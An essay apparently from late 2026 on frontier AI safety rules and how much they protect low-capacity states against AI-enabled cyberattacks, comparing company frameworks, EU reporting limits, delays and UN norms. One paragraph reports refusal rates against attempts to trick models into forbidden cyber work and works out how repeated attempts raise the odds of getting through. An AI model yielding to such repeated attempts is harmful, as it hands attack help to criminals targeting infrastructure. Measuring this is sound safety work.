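| White House Accord | The companies' safety teams and outside auditors | The dated commitments concern internal controls | Auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
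| Paris Call | Outsiders, "where appropriate" | Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents | None |
| Amodei's proposals | Outsiders, some of them inside the company | A government with the power to block risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

Companies run most tests of frontier AI, and governments mainly receive the results. An outside review of Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment and its limited accountability to outsiders. This is a problem for every government, but one with more capacity can at least ask its own institute to repeat a test.

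The EU gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model, counted from when the developer learns that its model played a part in the incident. These limits are reasonable for an investigator, but a defender needs warning sooner, since an attack may be over in hours. Developers can alert their own staff faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm for the company's training runs that should reach staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying behaviour.

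The rules' geographic scope matters as much as speed. If criminals used a European or American model to shut down Malawi's electricity company, the code could lead the developer to report the attack to EU authorities, but it would not require anyone to tell Malawi's government. The AI Act also defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU's own market. Californian law has the same limit.

The code requires developers to estimate when they expect a model to reach a higher risk tier, and METR's template has a heading for these estimates. They could help a distant government more than any incident report. The AI Office receives the full framework, while everyone else gets a summary. If the summaries gave the estimated dates, a small government could start its slowest jobs, such as renegotiating a hosting contract, before the model existed.

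### What happened when OpenAI gave warning

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its coming model Astra might cross the company's highest cyber threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the US administration that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the general release on 3 September, 27 days after the public notice.

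One advantage of publishing the notice was that it reached a national CERT in Malawi on the same day as everyone else. But 27 days was less time than any of the four jobs took in the earlier example of a government racing an open-weight model. Even taking forgotten servers offline took two months. In the patching example, the slow government would still have had 73% of its servers unpatched on day 27.

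This comparison makes OpenAI's notice look worse than it was. On release day the public got a version that refused most dangerous requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities. A government therefore had more than 27 days before criminals were likely to get the same abilities without safeguards. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, criminals will probably get them in March or April 2027.

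The notice also gave a small ministry nothing specific to do. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC did advise exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, but that would have been good advice without the warning.

### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on these rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI rules buy time and information.
2. Time and information help only those who can use them.
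3. Most states can't use them.
4. Therefore, the rules protect most states less than they appear to.

**The rules produce information and delays.** OpenAI published its reasons for the Critical rating, and Anthropic's policy requires regular reports on its models' risks, with some parts removed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back its newest model to develop stronger protections against hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January.

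A delay at one company gives the world more time only if others wait too. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. If a new rule delays the closed model until April and the open-weight developer keeps to its schedule, attackers still get the capability in July. Software makers with access to the closed model then have three months to adapt instead of six. The result would be better if the open-weight developer had been learning from the closed model, because its release would slip too.

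Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Developers can also use a delay to improve their safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The premise also leaves something out. Safeguards stop some attacks directly, and a safeguard is neither time nor information.

Time and information can help even a state that cannot use them itself, because other people can use the time on its behalf. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and began reporting them to its maintainers. Once they fix the flaws, Chrome will normally update itself everywhere, without any national CERT having to know that Astra exists.

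Like other repairs made at the source, this leaves out software that nobody updates and programs that only one country uses. A more accurate premise is that people without specialists benefit from the extra time mostly through products that others maintain for them.

Whether most states can use frontier AI rules depends on the task. Most can't test a model, since they are outside the Network, and even Kenya, a member, relied on partners in the joint tests. But most can receive a warning, because they have a national CERT that can read a public notice.

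The important question is whether warnings lead to action, and there is little evidence either way. Nobody has published how long national teams take to get a warning to the operators who need it, or how many operators then act on it. The PHP patch of October 2026 would make this easy to measure, because it went to every country on the same day.

Frontier AI rules protect most states less than they appear to. Low-capacity states get nearly the full benefit of safeguards on closed models and of software that updates itself. They benefit much less from advance notice, test reports and delays, which make up a large part of what the rules provide, and the rules give them almost no protection against ordinary fraud.

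Whether the rules appear to provide more than this depends on what officials believe. No survey shows that ministers in Zambia or Honduras think an auditor in San Francisco is protecting their customs systems. The argument is therefore stronger as a description of who benefits than as a claim that anyone has been misled.

### Controls at the source protect everyone

Defenders of the rules can reply that a model that refuses to attack a bank in London also refuses to attack a ministry in Lilongwe. This protection doesn't require the ministry to hire anyone, so it may help most in the states with the fewest specialists.

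There is fairly good evidence that developers' safeguards can limit the use of their models for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on its general models, while vetted defenders can get access with fewer blocks. Anthropic's September report describes no malicious hacking with its strongest models, which is consistent with the safeguards working. On OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

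Even at a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring that the figure leaves out, so the true chance is probably much lower. The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99%.

The controls' main weakness is that they cover only the models whose developers apply them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its protections do little for society unless all the relevant companies adopt similar ones. Its framework also lets it consider the weak safeguards of a comparable public model when judging how much risk its own release would add. If a strong open-weight model came out without safeguards, Google could reasonably conclude that loosening its own would add little risk. Weak protection on one model can therefore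 lead to weaker protection on others.

Legislation may leave gaps too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. This spares small firms, but a developer below both financial limits could release a dangerous model without testing it. An American law would also not bind a developer in China, even if anyone in the world could download its model.

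Controls at the source therefore protect low-capacity states best against the newest AI abilities, and only until an uncontrolled model matches them. The autumn 2026 attacks used cheap open models or resold access, so a ministry with default passwords was already in danger before Astra had safeguards.

### Rules that count on national defence

Another reply is that nobody designed these rules to replace a country's own defences, so it is unfair to criticise them for not repairing Vanuatu's network. Anthropic calls its policy one part of its approach to safety, and OpenAI's frameworks concern the company's own models.

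Some frontier AI rules assume that countries can defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks. Google DeepMind's framework is the clearest example. For each dangerous ability, it recommends how strongly developers should guard a model's files against theft. For cyber, it recommends Security Level 2+, two steps below the level it recommends for a model that could fully automate AI research. The framework reasons that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

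Google's claim is about the world's ability to defend itself and does not distinguish between countries. If someone stole such a model, a company with automated defences might adapt within weeks, but a government with three administrators probably wouldn't. Stronger security would also slow research that helps defenders, so Google may have chosen the right level, but the countries a mistake would harm most had no part in the decision.

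Other documents call for more than most governments can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may favour defenders. It recommends that governments set security requirements for developers and users, help modernise cyber defences, and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Britain could plausibly do all of this. Malawi could set a few requirements for its operators but could not build a testing institute before the window closed.

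Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. It also recommends that countries harmonise their standards where this is done through national regulation. A regulator would then need people who can tell a sound safety argument from one that is only well presented, which is the same scarce skill as judging someone else's test. Small states could do this together through a regional body, or accept another regulator's decision. The second option is much cheaper, but that regulator will have considered its own country's networks rather than theirs.

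### Clauses on capacity, and the money behind them

Several of the documents provide for helping others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to help improve cyber defence policies and tools once a model reaches the High capability threshold, but does not specify an amount or recipients. Anthropic put a large sum behind Project Glasswing, but chose members for the importance of their software rather than their need.

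The United Nations has come closest to establishing a duty to help other states. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under one norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Under another, they should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share the available remedies.

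The norm on assistance applies whatever the attacker's tools, so it covers AI-enabled attacks without new negotiation. But its wording leaves the hardest parts to the victim, which must notice the attack, know whom to ask and explain what it needs. Under this norm, nobody would have been obliged to help Costa Rica in the days before it noticed Conti's intrusion. The norm sets no deadline for a response and requires no funding, so a donor that answers within a month and offers advice by email has probably complied.

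Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of official contact points, so governments can find out whom to ask. Joining it costs a government almost nothing. A state could go further and agree in advance with two or three partners on who calls whom, which systems foreign staff may enter, and who pays for their flights.

In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a larger sum for AI in general, a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries. Divided equally among the 158 UN members outside the Network, that would be about $19 million each, less than the $25 million the United States gave Costa Rica for cybersecurity alone. The request was not specifically for defence, and a government might sensibly spend its share on schools or health data.

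### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could fill the largest gap in the existing rules, because governments would write it, with low-capacity states taking part. Those states had no part in writing the companies' rules, and only a few countries signed the Paris Call.

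If the present lag holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra seven or eight months before the framework is due in November 2027. UN negotiations also tend to run late, and the United States and China, which produce the strongest models, have so far not joined even the modest Paris Call. The framework would therefore have to be useful for later models.

Independent oversight could mean a body that reviews developers' tests and publishes its findings in language that any ministry can follow. A state with no specialists could use those findings as it uses weather forecasts from foreign satellites. An expert panel that sent confidential reports to the governments already running institutes would help other states very little.

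A useful clause on warnings could require any developer that tells one government that a model has crossed a cyber threshold to tell every contact point in the UN directory the same day, and to say which kinds of system are most at risk. The existence of a dangerous model is much less sensitive than the details of an unrepaired flaw, so the collapse of the PHP embargo is not a strong argument against sharing such warnings. OpenAI told the public about Astra the morning after it reached its conclusion. The clause would require similarly prompt and wide disclosure from developers that might prefer to tell only their own government.
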